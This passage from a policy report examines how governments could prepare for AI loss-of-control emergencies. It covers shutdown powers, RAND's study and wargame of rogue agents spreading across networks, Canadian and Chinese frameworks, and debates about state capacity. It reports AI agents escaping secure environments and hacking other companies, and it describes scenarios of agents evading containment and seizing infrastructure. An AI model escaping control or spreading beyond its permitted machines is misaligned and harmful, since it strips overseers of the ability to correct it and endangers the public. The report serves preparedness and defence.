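These safeguards are weaker than they look. Parliament would debate a shutdown but wouldn't have to approve it, whereas emergency regulations under the 2004 Act lapse unless Parliament approves them. The amendment set no limit on how long a shutdown could last. The right to apply to the High Court would arise only if the government used its enforcement powers against an operator suspected of breaking the rules. An operator that obeyed the order immediately would have to rely on an ordinary judicial review, which rarely leads to compensation. This puts compliant operators at a disadvantage, even though the government wants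 operators to obey an order first and challenge it later.

A few conditions would easily fix all of this without slowing down a minister who had good evidence. A shutdown order could expire after, say, three days unless a judge extended it, and after a week unless both Houses voted to continue it. Operators that complied could have an automatic right to compensation if the order proved unjustified. The law could require AISI to give the minister its written assessment before the order took effect, or within a day if there was no time, and to publish as much of it as possible afterwards.

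## Plans and exercises for an AI system outside human control

An order to shut down a data centre is useful only if ministers know which one to name. If an AI agent were running without permission on machines in a dozen countries, ministers and the company that built it might not know which data centres it was using.

In July 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study of how governments could prepare for such incidents. It defines a loss of control as a situation where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This excludes a terrorist's use of a model to plan an attack, because the model is doing what somebody wants. It also excludes a trading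 program that sells too fast, like the one in the flash crash of 2010, because the program isn't general-purpose.

### Why ordinary plans fit badly

If nobody intended the harm, the government has nobody to arrest or deter. Officials also often use an attacker's goals to predict the next move and decide, for example, whether to guard banks or power stations. They might have no such basis for predicting what a runaway AI agent will do.

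The event could also cross borders faster than governments can talk to one another. Suppose the number of copies of an agent multiplies by *g* between one search and the next, and each search removes a share *f* of them. Then:

copies after a search = copies after the previous search × *g* × (1 − *f*)

If the number of copies grows by a factor of *g* between searches and each search removes a fraction *f* of them, the number falls only if *g* × (1 − *f*) is less than 1. If the copies triple between searches, responders have to remove more than two thirds of them each time. If Britain held 5% of the copies and removed them all while other countries did nothing, *f* would be 0.05 and the total would still nearly triple. Searching more often makes *g* smaller, so frequent, fairly thorough searches could work better than infrequent, very thorough ones. Nobody knows what *g* would be for a real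 agent, and it might be barely above 1.

In an AI emergency, most of the information about what the system can do and how it has failed before would belong to a private company, whereas public bodies own most of the river gauges used in a flood. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, points out that governments can't coordinate a response to a threat they can't see.

AI systems outside human control have already caused problems on a small scale. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. More details of the July attack on Hugging Face were still coming out in August. In a letter on the UK Parliament website, a committee asked ministers what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments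 were still enough, which suggests that the rules were not very clear.

### Detection, escalation and containment

Somani and colleagues divide the response to a loss of control into detection, escalation and containment, and find gaps in all three. They don't include a separate stage for recovery, though a hospital, for example, would need to know when it could trust its computers again.

They find that governments and developers don't agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, or on the best warning signs. Developers do most of the testing and monitoring themselves, and outsiders check little of it. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Once people can download and modify a model, there may be no monitoring at all.

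They recommend a shared definition, agreed criteria for detection, standard tests, and more sharing of information, including about who is using large amounts of computing power. Records of computing power would be useful both before and during an emergency, because an agent has to run on somebody's machines, and a cloud company may notice unusual billing before anyone notices the agent behaving oddly.

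The study finds that AI companies' safety frameworks differ in how they escalate problems to people with the authority to deal with them, and that no clear threshold exists for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. This would be the easiest gap to close, since a threshold requires no new technology. For example, a government could require a call within the hour if an agent has run on any machine that its developer doesn't control, and convene ministers if it has reached a second organisation. Those thresholds may be wrong, but officials could correct them after a few false alarms.

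Somani and colleagues also want developers to write and practise escalation procedures, and governments to protect employees who report dangers. They say only that governments should consider compulsory reporting. They could have gone further, since companies often prefer to keep such problems quiet.

Containment is the hardest part. According to the study, firewalls and malware detection are essential but may be insufficient, and containment may fail altogether if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. The study's recommendations are vaguest here: developers should prepare "rapid and flexible" measures and do more research, and governments should help protect model weights from theft. An official couldn't write a contract for a containment measure described only as "flexible". The vagueness is probably honest, though, since the study also finds that containment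 will require advances in technical AI safety.

### RAND's exercise with a runaway AI

A separate team at RAND asked what senior officials would do if such an emergency happened anyway. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which the team ran four times over two months from spring 2025. Players acted as members of the US Principals Committee, the group of cabinet-level officials who advise the President on national security.

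In the first half of the exercise, a huge cyber attack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the computers that run water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible, and the players have to decide whom to suspect, how to respond, and how to prevent another attack. In the second half, set a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents don't communicate, and they have spread around the world and begun to take over factories for no known reason.

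Fifty people took part across the four runs, 17 of them current or former government officials and 33 of them analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts, while all 11 in the fourth had worked in government, three of them at the most senior level.

In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. The table shows what they wanted to do about each suspect and the likely consequence if they had guessed wrong.

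| Suspect | What the players wanted | Likely cost of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | A confrontation with a country whose help the United States needs |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably including China | Days spent looking for people who don't exist |
| A runaway AI | Work with China at once to lock down networks | The real attacker gains time, and perhaps a view of American defences |

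The players thought these responses largely ruled one another out. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the South China Sea while asking it to help search the world's data centres. The players also leaned towards more aggressive action when they were unsure whether more attacks were coming. This combination is worrying because officials would probably know least about the cause, and fear further attacks most, in the first days of a real crisis.

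Smith and colleagues report that the players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame. They chose to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. This is all-hazards planning again, and it seems the right approach, because a government could prepare all of these measures before a crisis without first persuading sceptics that AI might one day escape control.

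#### What the players could not do

The players wanted to switch off the dangerous machines and leave the rest running, but they doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, and they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors when they tried to choose which infrastructure to disconnect first. Any selective shutdown would also need the cooperation of the companies that make and run the machines, some of which are abroad.

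In all four runs, participants wanted to strike back at the agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. These weapons could easily do more damage to hospitals and telephone networks than the agents had.

Players in one run realised the agents would probably have compromised the telephone networks too, so officials might have no reliable way to coordinate. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree. Some players wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, but others thought people would smash equipment the country needed.

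Many players concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as the scenario assumed. They wanted a plan written in advance, backup systems for essentials such as food, finance and health care, and a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model. They weren't sure where that team would come from, since most people with the skills work for AI companies.

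### The workshop in Ottawa

Canada's government has looked at a wider range of futures. On 26 March 2025 its Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry.

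*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five scenarios for 2030 based on three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier.

In "AI Stall", progress nearly stops, and the main worries are misuse and slow adoption. In "Precarious Precipice", AI is advanced and mostly controllable, but society depends on it so heavily that people gradually lose their place in decisions. In "Hypercompetition", there are two or more controllable superintelligent systems (systems far more capable than people), and their owners could fight an extremely fast war. In "Hyperpower", there is only one such system, and its owner could become a global tyrant. In "Rogue ASI", nobody can control the superintelligence, and humanity might not survive.

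The workshop's main finding was that governments must prepare for the full range of possibilities, including human-level AI or superintelligence within five years. The recommendations include limits on AI in areas such as nuclear launch, arms-control agreements between the leading AI powers, and a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. Countries such as Canada, which can't impose these measures on the leading powers, should draft agreements that those powers could join later.

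The finding is sensible, but the workshop is weak evidence for it. Three of the five scenarios assume superintelligence, and the participants received them beforehand in a background paper. After spending the day on the subject, they were unlikely to decide that governments could ignore it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose the scenarios to highlight neglected risks rather than for their likelihood, and they present the results as a starting point that doesn't necessarily reflect every participant's view.

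The five scenarios also omit the case an emergency planner would probably face first, which is a system outside human control that is not superintelligent. The only uncontrollable system in the scenarios is a superintelligence, and the recommended response is to prevent anyone from building it. The agents that broke into other companies in 2026 were not superintelligent. A sixth scenario, in which nobody can find an agent of ordinary ability for two weeks, would give officials a case they could rehearse.

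### How much the exercises can prove

All four of RAND's groups wanted a private channel to China for use in such a crisis. If only half of all groups like these would ask for one, the chance of all four doing so would be about 6%. Their agreement is therefore some evidence of how American officials and analysts think about the problem, but it is weaker than the arithmetic suggests, because RAND wrote one scenario for all four groups, made small changes to it between runs, and chose many of the players for their interest in AI. RAND also funded the work partly with gifts from donors worried about AI risk, such as Jaan Tallinn, although it says donors have no influence on its findings.

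Even unanimous agreement would not show that such a channel would work, or that agents could spread as they did in the scenario. Because the designers chose both the attack and its cause, the exercise can't give a probability for a loss of control.

Exercises are quite good at revealing gaps. When a former senior official asks for a list of machines to disconnect and nobody in the room knows of one, it is reasonable to suspect that the list doesn't exist, or at least that the people who would need it don't have it. A serious gap is worth fixing even if only a dozen people noticed it.

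RAND plans further runs in which the players get some of what they asked for, such as a way to identify the source of an attack quickly. These should be more informative, because comparing groups with and without a tool gives some idea of how much it helps. But neither RAND's exercise nor the Canadian workshop tested real emergency arrangements. A government could do so by phoning the emergency contacts of 20 cloud companies at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and counting how many answer, and how many of those have the authority to disconnect a customer. Ministers would learn more about their real position from this than from a role-play.

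### China's four phases

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" among the areas that need mass monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security. Two months later, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that the country should establish early warning and emergency response systems for AI. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophes.

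They may be right, but the wording allows other readings. The Chinese word for "security" also means "safety", and most of China's existing AI rules deal with things such as illegal content, discrimination and data, so an official could read the plan's entry as covering a chatbot that spreads rumours. The AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the national committee for cyber security standards, is better evidence because it names both weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control as risks, though it is not binding.

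China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases. In September 2025 TC260 applied the same phases in guidance for companies that provide generative AI. The guidance sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, so in principle a Chinese company has the kind of scale that RAND found missing from the industry's frameworks. The ten categories come from an existing standard for security incidents in general, so the scale's usefulness depends on where a runaway agent would fall among them.

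Zhang and colleagues, who work at universities in China, Britain and the United States, think the system is underdeveloped for catastrophes. They propose that regulators require every frontier developer to have a "frontier safety policy", which commits the developer in advance to particular safety measures if its model turns out to have particular dangerous abilities. The table separates what is in the official guidance from what they would add.

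| Phase | Official guidance for AI providers | Zhang and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Invest in preparations before an emergency | Set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and commit to safety measures at each one |
| Monitoring and early warning | Monitor continuously, preferably with automated checks on what goes into and comes out of the model | Test models for those abilities at set intervals |
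| Response and rescue | Act quickly | Outside the core of the proposal |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Review the response afterwards | Outside the core of the proposal |

Some Chinese organisations already do part of this voluntarily. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework with "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had promised in December 2024 to test models before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves, but has not published the results.

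The proposal is presented as the equivalent of fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and better prevention would help. However, a threshold for when developers should be careful doesn't give a provincial official a plan for responding to an agent that is already running on a thousand machines. China and Britain may each have internal plans for that, but the public guidance is thinnest for the phase when speed would matter most.

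One advantage of the four phases is that Chinese emergency officials already know them from floods and epidemics, so they would not have to learn a new structure in a crisis.

### Britain's work on runaway agents

Britain identified the risk before it started work on a response. The science department's AI risk register covered loss of control by February 2026, but the government did not announce the work by the NCSC and AISI on incidents involving AI agents until October. The October measures also included the work on reporting near misses. The Cabinet Office called them "first steps" and said it would settle the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out the measures.

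Pairing the NCSC with AISI makes sense because the NCSC knows how to get an intruder out of a network and AISI knows how frontier models behave. But AISI is part of the science department, the NCSC belongs to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and neither runs the data centres. Their plan will need to specify who leads, what event starts the response, and who may tell a cloud company to disconnect a customer. It should also include the home telephone numbers of a few engineers at each frontier developer, who would probably know more about the system than anyone in Whitehall.

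On 29 November, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister about the growing risks from AI in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham had the letter published the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

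Much of the letter concerned AI companies' use of their own models to build the next ones. A German blog post, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), gives figures for this. Anthropic reported that AI was leading 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's researchers each directed agents that did almost six working days of work per day, up from half a day at the start of the year. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that this use of AI had made models improve about twice as fast as before.

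If that estimate is right, emergency plans will also go out of date about twice as fast. A plan based on a certain level of AI ability that would once have lasted two years might now last one.

The number of agents also affects how often near misses happen. ai-monitor reports that about 30,000 agents run at once on Anthropic's internal platform. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent causes a serious near miss once in every million days of work. That would be an excellent safety record for a person, but 30,000 agents would produce a near miss about every 33 days at one company. A government that heard about each one would soon know much better what to plan for.

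Burnham's response was mostly diplomatic. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and he wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office listed four principles, two of which bear on emergencies. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, and developers should report incidents quickly. AISI was to publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami. A compact might eventually produce the shared definition and thresholds that RAND called for, though Chatham House warns that large international forums move too slowly to be much use during an emergency.

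### A hotline to Beijing

On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for cooperation with China on crisis hotlines for AI, according to *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026). She also asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent experts test their models before release. *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) quotes her explanation that "Released models cannot be recalled".

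Metreweli explained some of her reasoning in a speech to the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar (official transcript, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, 2026). She said that hostile acts short of war have no established rules, so the risk of misunderstanding and escalation is growing, and that autonomous tools could add "unprecedented danger". She valued Britain's quiet channels to its adversaries, who she said are often just as worried. She announced no agreement with Beijing, according to Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026).

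A hotline has a good precedent in the line between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Players in RAND's exercise also wanted one, and the Belfer Center's biodefence study proposed a similar channel for biological crises. A hotline costs almost nothing, and it would have helped in the first half of the RAND exercise, when some players were considering war with a country that hadn't attacked them.

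A call on the hotline would be hard to trust because a guilty government would make one too. Suppose an attack on Chinese power stations comes from machines in Britain, and Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that a runaway agent is responsible and a 70% chance that the British government is. London calls to say that it has lost control of an agent. If Britain would make that call 95% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was a lie, the call should raise Beijing's estimate that an agent is responsible from 30% to only about 40%.

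Suppose British engineers also send technical records that they could fake convincingly only 10% of the time. The estimate then rises from about 40% to about 87%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a hotline between leaders would achieve much less than one that also connected technical experts who already knew one another. Chatham House recommends channels between experts for a similar reason, and notes that they can keep working when ordinary diplomacy breaks down.

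Sharing such records with China could reveal weaknesses in British networks, or a company's trade secrets, to a government that spies on both. British officials would need to agree in advance on what they could send, and to ask the developers, who would probably own the records. Since most frontier developers are American, British officials might often have to contact the US government before they had anything useful to tell China.

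## The argument that states have little capacity to respond

A hotline or a shutdown order is useful only to a government that can act on it in time. Some peers, former officials and AI researchers doubt that governments could. Most of them think governments are currently unprepared. Others think governments could not manage a fast AI-enabled emergency without the AI companies, and a few come close to saying that no government could handle the worst emergencies at all.

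### Who holds each view

The claim that governments are not ready has the broadest support. In November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee wrote that the British government "appears complacent" and that the country is "underprepared". The committee evidently thought this could be fixed. Its main recommendations, listed in UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), include a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience and a single national strategy with regularly tested plans. *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026), published in December by the Institute for Government, a think tank, likewise discusses what Andy Burnham's government can do to navigate the risks of AI.

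Some former insiders agree. Fiona Hill, who worked with Theresa May in government, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in March that ministers and officials should fix their own preparations before asking the public to prepare. Otherwise, she expected people to ask, "What have you done to prepare?" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). She was worried about drones rather than AI.

Ministers accept part of the criticism. In its 2025 resilience plan, the Cabinet Office admitted that the government had been less prepared for Covid-19 than it should have been. Pat McFadden wrote in the foreword that "the state cannot do it alone". Sixteen months later, attackers struck the Department for Work and Pensions, which McFadden then led.

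An earlier Lords committee had already reached much the same conclusion in its 2021 report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. Behr's *Is the UK Prepared for a Major Threat?* summarised the report at the time. The UK could have fixed a good deal in the five years since, so people who think the problem is fixable should perhaps be less confident that governments will fix it.

The research organisation Forethought argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the US government is falling behind the private sector in using AI, and that a growing gap would leave it "unable to effectively respond to AI-driven existential challenges". It recommends preparing for "state capacity collapse", in which the federal government is largely ineffective. Preparations could include developing private or foreign substitutes for key government functions, or working directly with AI companies on safety. Forethought calls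 this scenario worryingly probable, but doesn't predict that it will happen.

It is harder to find anyone who says outright that no state could cope. The Washington Times (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that "no one is prepared" for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly. His statement does not imply that states are unable to prepare.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025 and is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his view that a real loss of control is "entirely possible if we do not act", which implies that acting would help.

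The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy comes closest to making this argument. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%, which leaves one chance in 10,000 that efforts by governments or anyone else would succeed. The same article quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, as saying that people who give such probabilities are just guessing, though he gives one himself. It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems can't make humanity lose control. That finding is reassuring about current systems, but it doesn't address whether a government could respond to a more capable one.

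Evidence for the mild claim does little to support the extreme one. A ministry with old computers and untested plans is unprepared, but this doesn't show that a government with new computers and good plans would also fail. The argument's four premises, about speed, expertise, old computers and untested plans, mostly support the two milder claims.

### Speed

Lord Harris of Haringey, who chairs the National Preparedness Commission, told the peers that the pace and unpredictability of events would test resilience even more than before. He added that when the government spends money on one emergency, for example by helping people with their fuel bills, it has less to spend on preparing for others. He was talking about a crisis in oil supplies, but the same would be true of AI, because a department that has just paid to recover from one attack has less money to prepare for the next.

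Hill thought that China had an advantage because its leaders can move quickly and don't have to worry about parliamentary terms. Lord Spellar, a member of the committee, replied that dictatorships may have been more efficient at the start of the Second World War, but that democracies ran a better war effort once they got going. He is probably right about long wars, but in an emergency that lasts six hours, a democracy may never get past the slow start.

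Governments can make some decisions before an emergency, though. They could let a duty officer isolate a network under agreed conditions without waiting for a minister. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this rule causes 20 false alarms a year, each costing £1 million, and that a real attack comes once every ten years. If acting immediately saves £500 million in that attack, the rule costs £20 million a year and saves an average of £50 million. Delay is expensive enough that a government could tolerate quite a lot of mistakes.

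*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow thought that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend closely on one another, because nobody can foresee every combination of failures and there is little slack in which to notice and correct an error. Jackson points out that companies are now adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to systems that already fit this description. A government could make decisions much faster and still not understand what had gone wrong or know what to isolate.

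### Expertise and computing power

AI companies often warn about progress that the public and government can't see, according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026). The computing infrastructure is also mostly in private hands. POST, Parliament's science research office, reports that American technology giants hold about two thirds of the European cloud market, and that ten operators earn 80% of data-centre revenue. It also lists understanding AI concepts and algorithms as a critical skills gap in the British workforce.

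In a recent attack on South Korean financial companies, a hacker from China allegedly used tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker then asked Claude Code, made by the American company Anthropic, for help finding places to sell the data. South Korea would have needed cooperation from companies in both countries to cut off this help, and even that might not have stopped anyone from using a downloaded model.

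But relying on companies doesn't make a government powerless. Governments also rely on private companies for electricity and food, and they can still respond to a blackout. With AI, however, governments have much less practice working with the companies, and a company's own model may have caused the emergency.

The companies may not know how to stop it either. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment (making a model's aims match what people intend) or monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full speed "for much longer". An Anthropic employee says in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. People who argue that governments need the companies may therefore be overestimating what the companies can do.

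Forethought proposes addressing the shortage of expertise by hiring more technical staff, making it easier for officials to buy AI, and modernising the government's computers and data. In case that happens too slowly, it suggests preparing "emergency teams" of AI experts whom the government could borrow in a crisis. This seems a good idea, provided the experts get their security clearances beforehand.

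A permanent team with six specialists on duty at all hours would need only about 36 people. Each post takes about five people working 35-hour weeks, or perhaps six after allowing for holidays and illness. The government would have to compete with AI companies' salaries, but a rich country could afford to pay 36 people very well. The lack of such a team is therefore better evidence that governments give the work low priority than that they are unable to do it.

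### Old computers

POST reports that in 2024, 28% of the British public sector's computer systems were "risky legacy" technology, meaning they were outdated, difficult to update and at high risk from attack. During an AI-enabled attack, engineers might want to install a fix within hours but find that the supplier stopped making fixes years ago.

Most public services depend on several systems. If 28% of systems are risky and a service depends on five of them, chosen at random, there is an 81% chance that at least one is risky. With ten systems, the chance is 96%. Old systems aren't always exposed, since an AI agent may find it harder to reach a 30-year-old machine with no internet connection than a new one in the cloud. Still, a department could replace most of its old systems and remain vulnerable through the ones it kept.

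City AM's *Taxpayers on the hook over ‘dangerously outdated’ government IT systems* describes a report by the think tank Re:State, which found that nearly a quarter of 319 central government systems had the highest risk rating in January 2025, a larger share than in earlier assessments. This figure is slightly newer and lower than the 28% for the public sector as a whole, but it probably doesn't show an improvement. TechRadar's *One in four UK government computer systems are running on outdated technology* explains that it covers only systems that officials had assessed under a special framework for old technology, a small group that they already had reason to examine. In some NHS and police organisations, the share with the highest rating may be as much as 70%. Ark Data Centres, which supported the report, could gain if departments replaced their old systems.

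In 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that 21 of the 72 highest-risk systems still lacked the funding for repairs that the government had promised, according to Computing's *Legacy tech is blocking UK government’s AI plans, says watchdog*. Seventy-two is 23% of 319, so these may well be the same systems that Re:State counted.

Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for 2026. Re:State found that about 15% of public bodies couldn't give an accurate picture of their own old technology. In May 2026 the science department told the Public Accounts Committee that it couldn't use its 2024 data to rank old systems across government by priority, partly because the data were incomplete and nobody had updated them (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026). This is arguably worse than a bad number, because a team trying to remove an intruder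 needs to know which machines exist.

The UK government has made some progress. According to its *Understanding our digital systems*, officials extended vulnerability scanning to local councils in July 2025 and planned stronger standards for records of digital assets a year later. Replacing the systems is harder. POST notes that high costs, skills gaps and divided responsibilities hinder replacement, and that funding decisions have tended to favour programmes with quick, predictable returns. Security spending rarely has a predictable return because it succeeds by preventing incidents.

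### Plans that nobody has tested

The Lords committee counted dozens of British committees, strategies and frameworks with "resilience" in the title, and found that most of them weren't connected to the others. Harris was unsure who the national risk register was for. He told the peers that large companies already know most of what it contains, while someone running a small business can hardly prepare for all 89 acute risks it listed at the time. He wanted separate versions for different readers.

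A plan can look thorough and still fail if planners test the wrong things or ignore the results of the right tests, and both have happened recently in Britain.

### Covid-19 as a test

Pandemic influenza had been at or near the top of the register since the first edition in 2008, yet Britain was not ready for the pandemic in 2020. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, the chair, Baroness Hallett, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She found "fatal strategic flaws" in how officials had assessed the risks and in how they thought the consequences could be managed and prevented. She also described the bodies responsible for emergency planning as "labyrinthine".

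Besides choosing the wrong virus in the risk assessment, officials had relied too heavily on a single influenza scenario and had concentrated on coping with a disease's effects rather than stopping its spread. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024) describes how the government abandoned its main plan, a strategy from 2011, when the pandemic came.

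The tests didn't correct these mistakes. Exercise Cygnus, a large rehearsal in 2016, found that Britain's plans were insufficient for a severe influenza pandemic. City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry* reports that the inquiry found a "failure to learn sufficiently" from past exercises and "groupthink" among the government's advisers. By the end of 2023, more than 235,000 people had died with Covid-19. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that the inquiry thought better preparation might have avoided some of the harm and expense, and that it called for an independent statutory body to take charge of preparedness.

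Planning for AI could have the same problem. An official could write and rehearse a detailed scenario for one kind of runaway agent, then face something quite different. If the scenario assumed that the agent would attack power stations, for example, there might be nobody watching the payment systems.

#### What the state did well

The same government also did some things very quickly. *Module 4 Chair's Statement* (Hallett) calls the Covid-19 vaccines and the discovery of an effective treatment two of the pandemic's success stories. New vaccines usually take 10 to 20 years to develop and approve, according to the statement, but the public began receiving a Covid-19 vaccine within a year of the first British cases. A study mentioned in *Covid-19 vaccine rollout a "success story"* (Boad, 2026) estimated that the pace of vaccination saved nearly half a million lives.

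The Covid vaccination programme shows that the state had some capacity to respond. The health services gave about 132 million vaccinations in 2021, or more than 360,000 a day, and 87% of people over 12 had received two doses by June 2022 (Healthcare Management, *Covid vaccine 'an extraordinary feat' but trust must be rebuilt, inquiry finds*).

Income support was even quicker. On 20 March 2020, the government announced the furlough scheme, which paid up to 80% of the wages of people who couldn't work. Employers could claim a month later, and the scheme eventually supported 11.7 million jobs. It worked so quickly largely because the tax authority already had up-to-date payroll records for almost every employee. The authority knew much less about the incomes of self-employed people, who had to wait longer.

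The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported in July 2026 that failures in buying protective equipment had left frontline workers without adequate protection and wasted billions of pounds (*Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE*, 2026). Officials were competing with other countries for the same masks and gowns, using a procurement system they had not prepared for that competition.

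The successes built on earlier work. Scientists had studied related viruses for years, and the tax authority had built its payroll system for ordinary taxes. On this evidence, governments can improvise quickly when they already have most of the expertise and systems they need, but they struggle to create them in an emergency. That is a good reason to build expertise and replace old computers now.

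The vaccines are evidence against general pessimism about the state, but they don't show that it can manage without companies, because companies made them. They also don't show that the state can act within hours. A year is extremely fast for a vaccine and a month is fast for a new benefit, but an AI agent might finish its work in an afternoon.

In July 2026 the government appointed Patrick Vallance, its chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, to chair its AI taskforce. Saran (2026), in *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair*, reported that the new body would draw on the best practices of its Covid-19 predecessor. The speed and outside expertise are worth copying, but the vaccine effort had an unusually clear goal, and there is no equivalent product that Vallance could buy to end an AI emergency.

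### Preparations that work whatever the cause

Defenders of all-hazards planning have a good answer to the premise about speed, because generators and stored water don't depend on a fast decision or an AI expert. Such preparations would also protect people from a runaway agent, even if nobody knew how to stop it.

However, they need spare capacity. Hallett found that British public services, particularly health and social care, were running close to or beyond capacity before Covid-19. A hospital with 1,000 beds that normally fills 950 of them has room for 50 extra patients. If it normally filled 850, it would have room for 150, but in most years the additional 100 empty beds would look like waste.

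General preparations also depend on supplies. The Lords committee found that Britain imports 80% of the active ingredient for penicillin antibiotics from China and that its last antibiotic factory closed in 2025. A country in that position could have a good plan for treating the victims of a bacterial attack and still run out of medicine. The food supply is also concentrated, with nine retailers selling about 94.5% of the food that people buy in British supermarkets. An attacker could disrupt much of that supply by hitting a few companies, although the small number would also make it easier for the government to coordinate a response.

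Testing would improve these plans, and the committee wants the law to require companies and public services to hold regular stress tests. But stored food does not give a government the expertise to end the attack, and the stores will eventually run out if the attack continues.

### AI in the hands of defenders

Governments can use AI to respond as quickly as attackers act. POST lists several ways, including detecting unusual network activity and dealing with it in real time, finding vulnerabilities in software, and summarising incidents for the people handling them. Defenders also have some advantages. They can inspect their own software before an attacker sees it, and developers can give them access to a new model before its general release. A supplier's fix for a flaw can also protect every customer that installs it.

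This is the best available reply to the premise about speed, and the British pilots of AI in cyber defence suggest that it works at least on a modest scale. But it helps less with old computers, because finding 500 flaws in a benefits system is of limited use if only two people still understand it. POST also warns that AI can't modernise old software by itself and that its mistakes could be severe.

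Using AI for defence also makes the government more dependent on the companies that supply the AI. If a model goes wrong and the government's defences run on it, the government might have to choose between shutting the model down and defending itself. Buying from more than one company would reduce this danger, and so would keeping a capable downloaded model on the government's own machines.

Forethought sees risks in governments adopting AI too slowly or too quickly. A government that waits too long may not be able to oversee companies with much better technology than its own, while one that hurries may deploy unsafe systems or give someone a way to undermine its independence. Forethought is particularly worried that a government will delay for years and then rush after a disaster, when officials would have little time for checks. The sensible course is to write simple safeguards now for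 emergency use and start with tasks where a mistake would do little damage.

### New laws after a disaster

Parliament can quickly create powers the government lacks. The government introduced the Coronavirus Act on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. American politicians have also cooperated in emergencies. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), a Democratic congressional aide cites Covid-19 and the 2008 financial crisis as examples.

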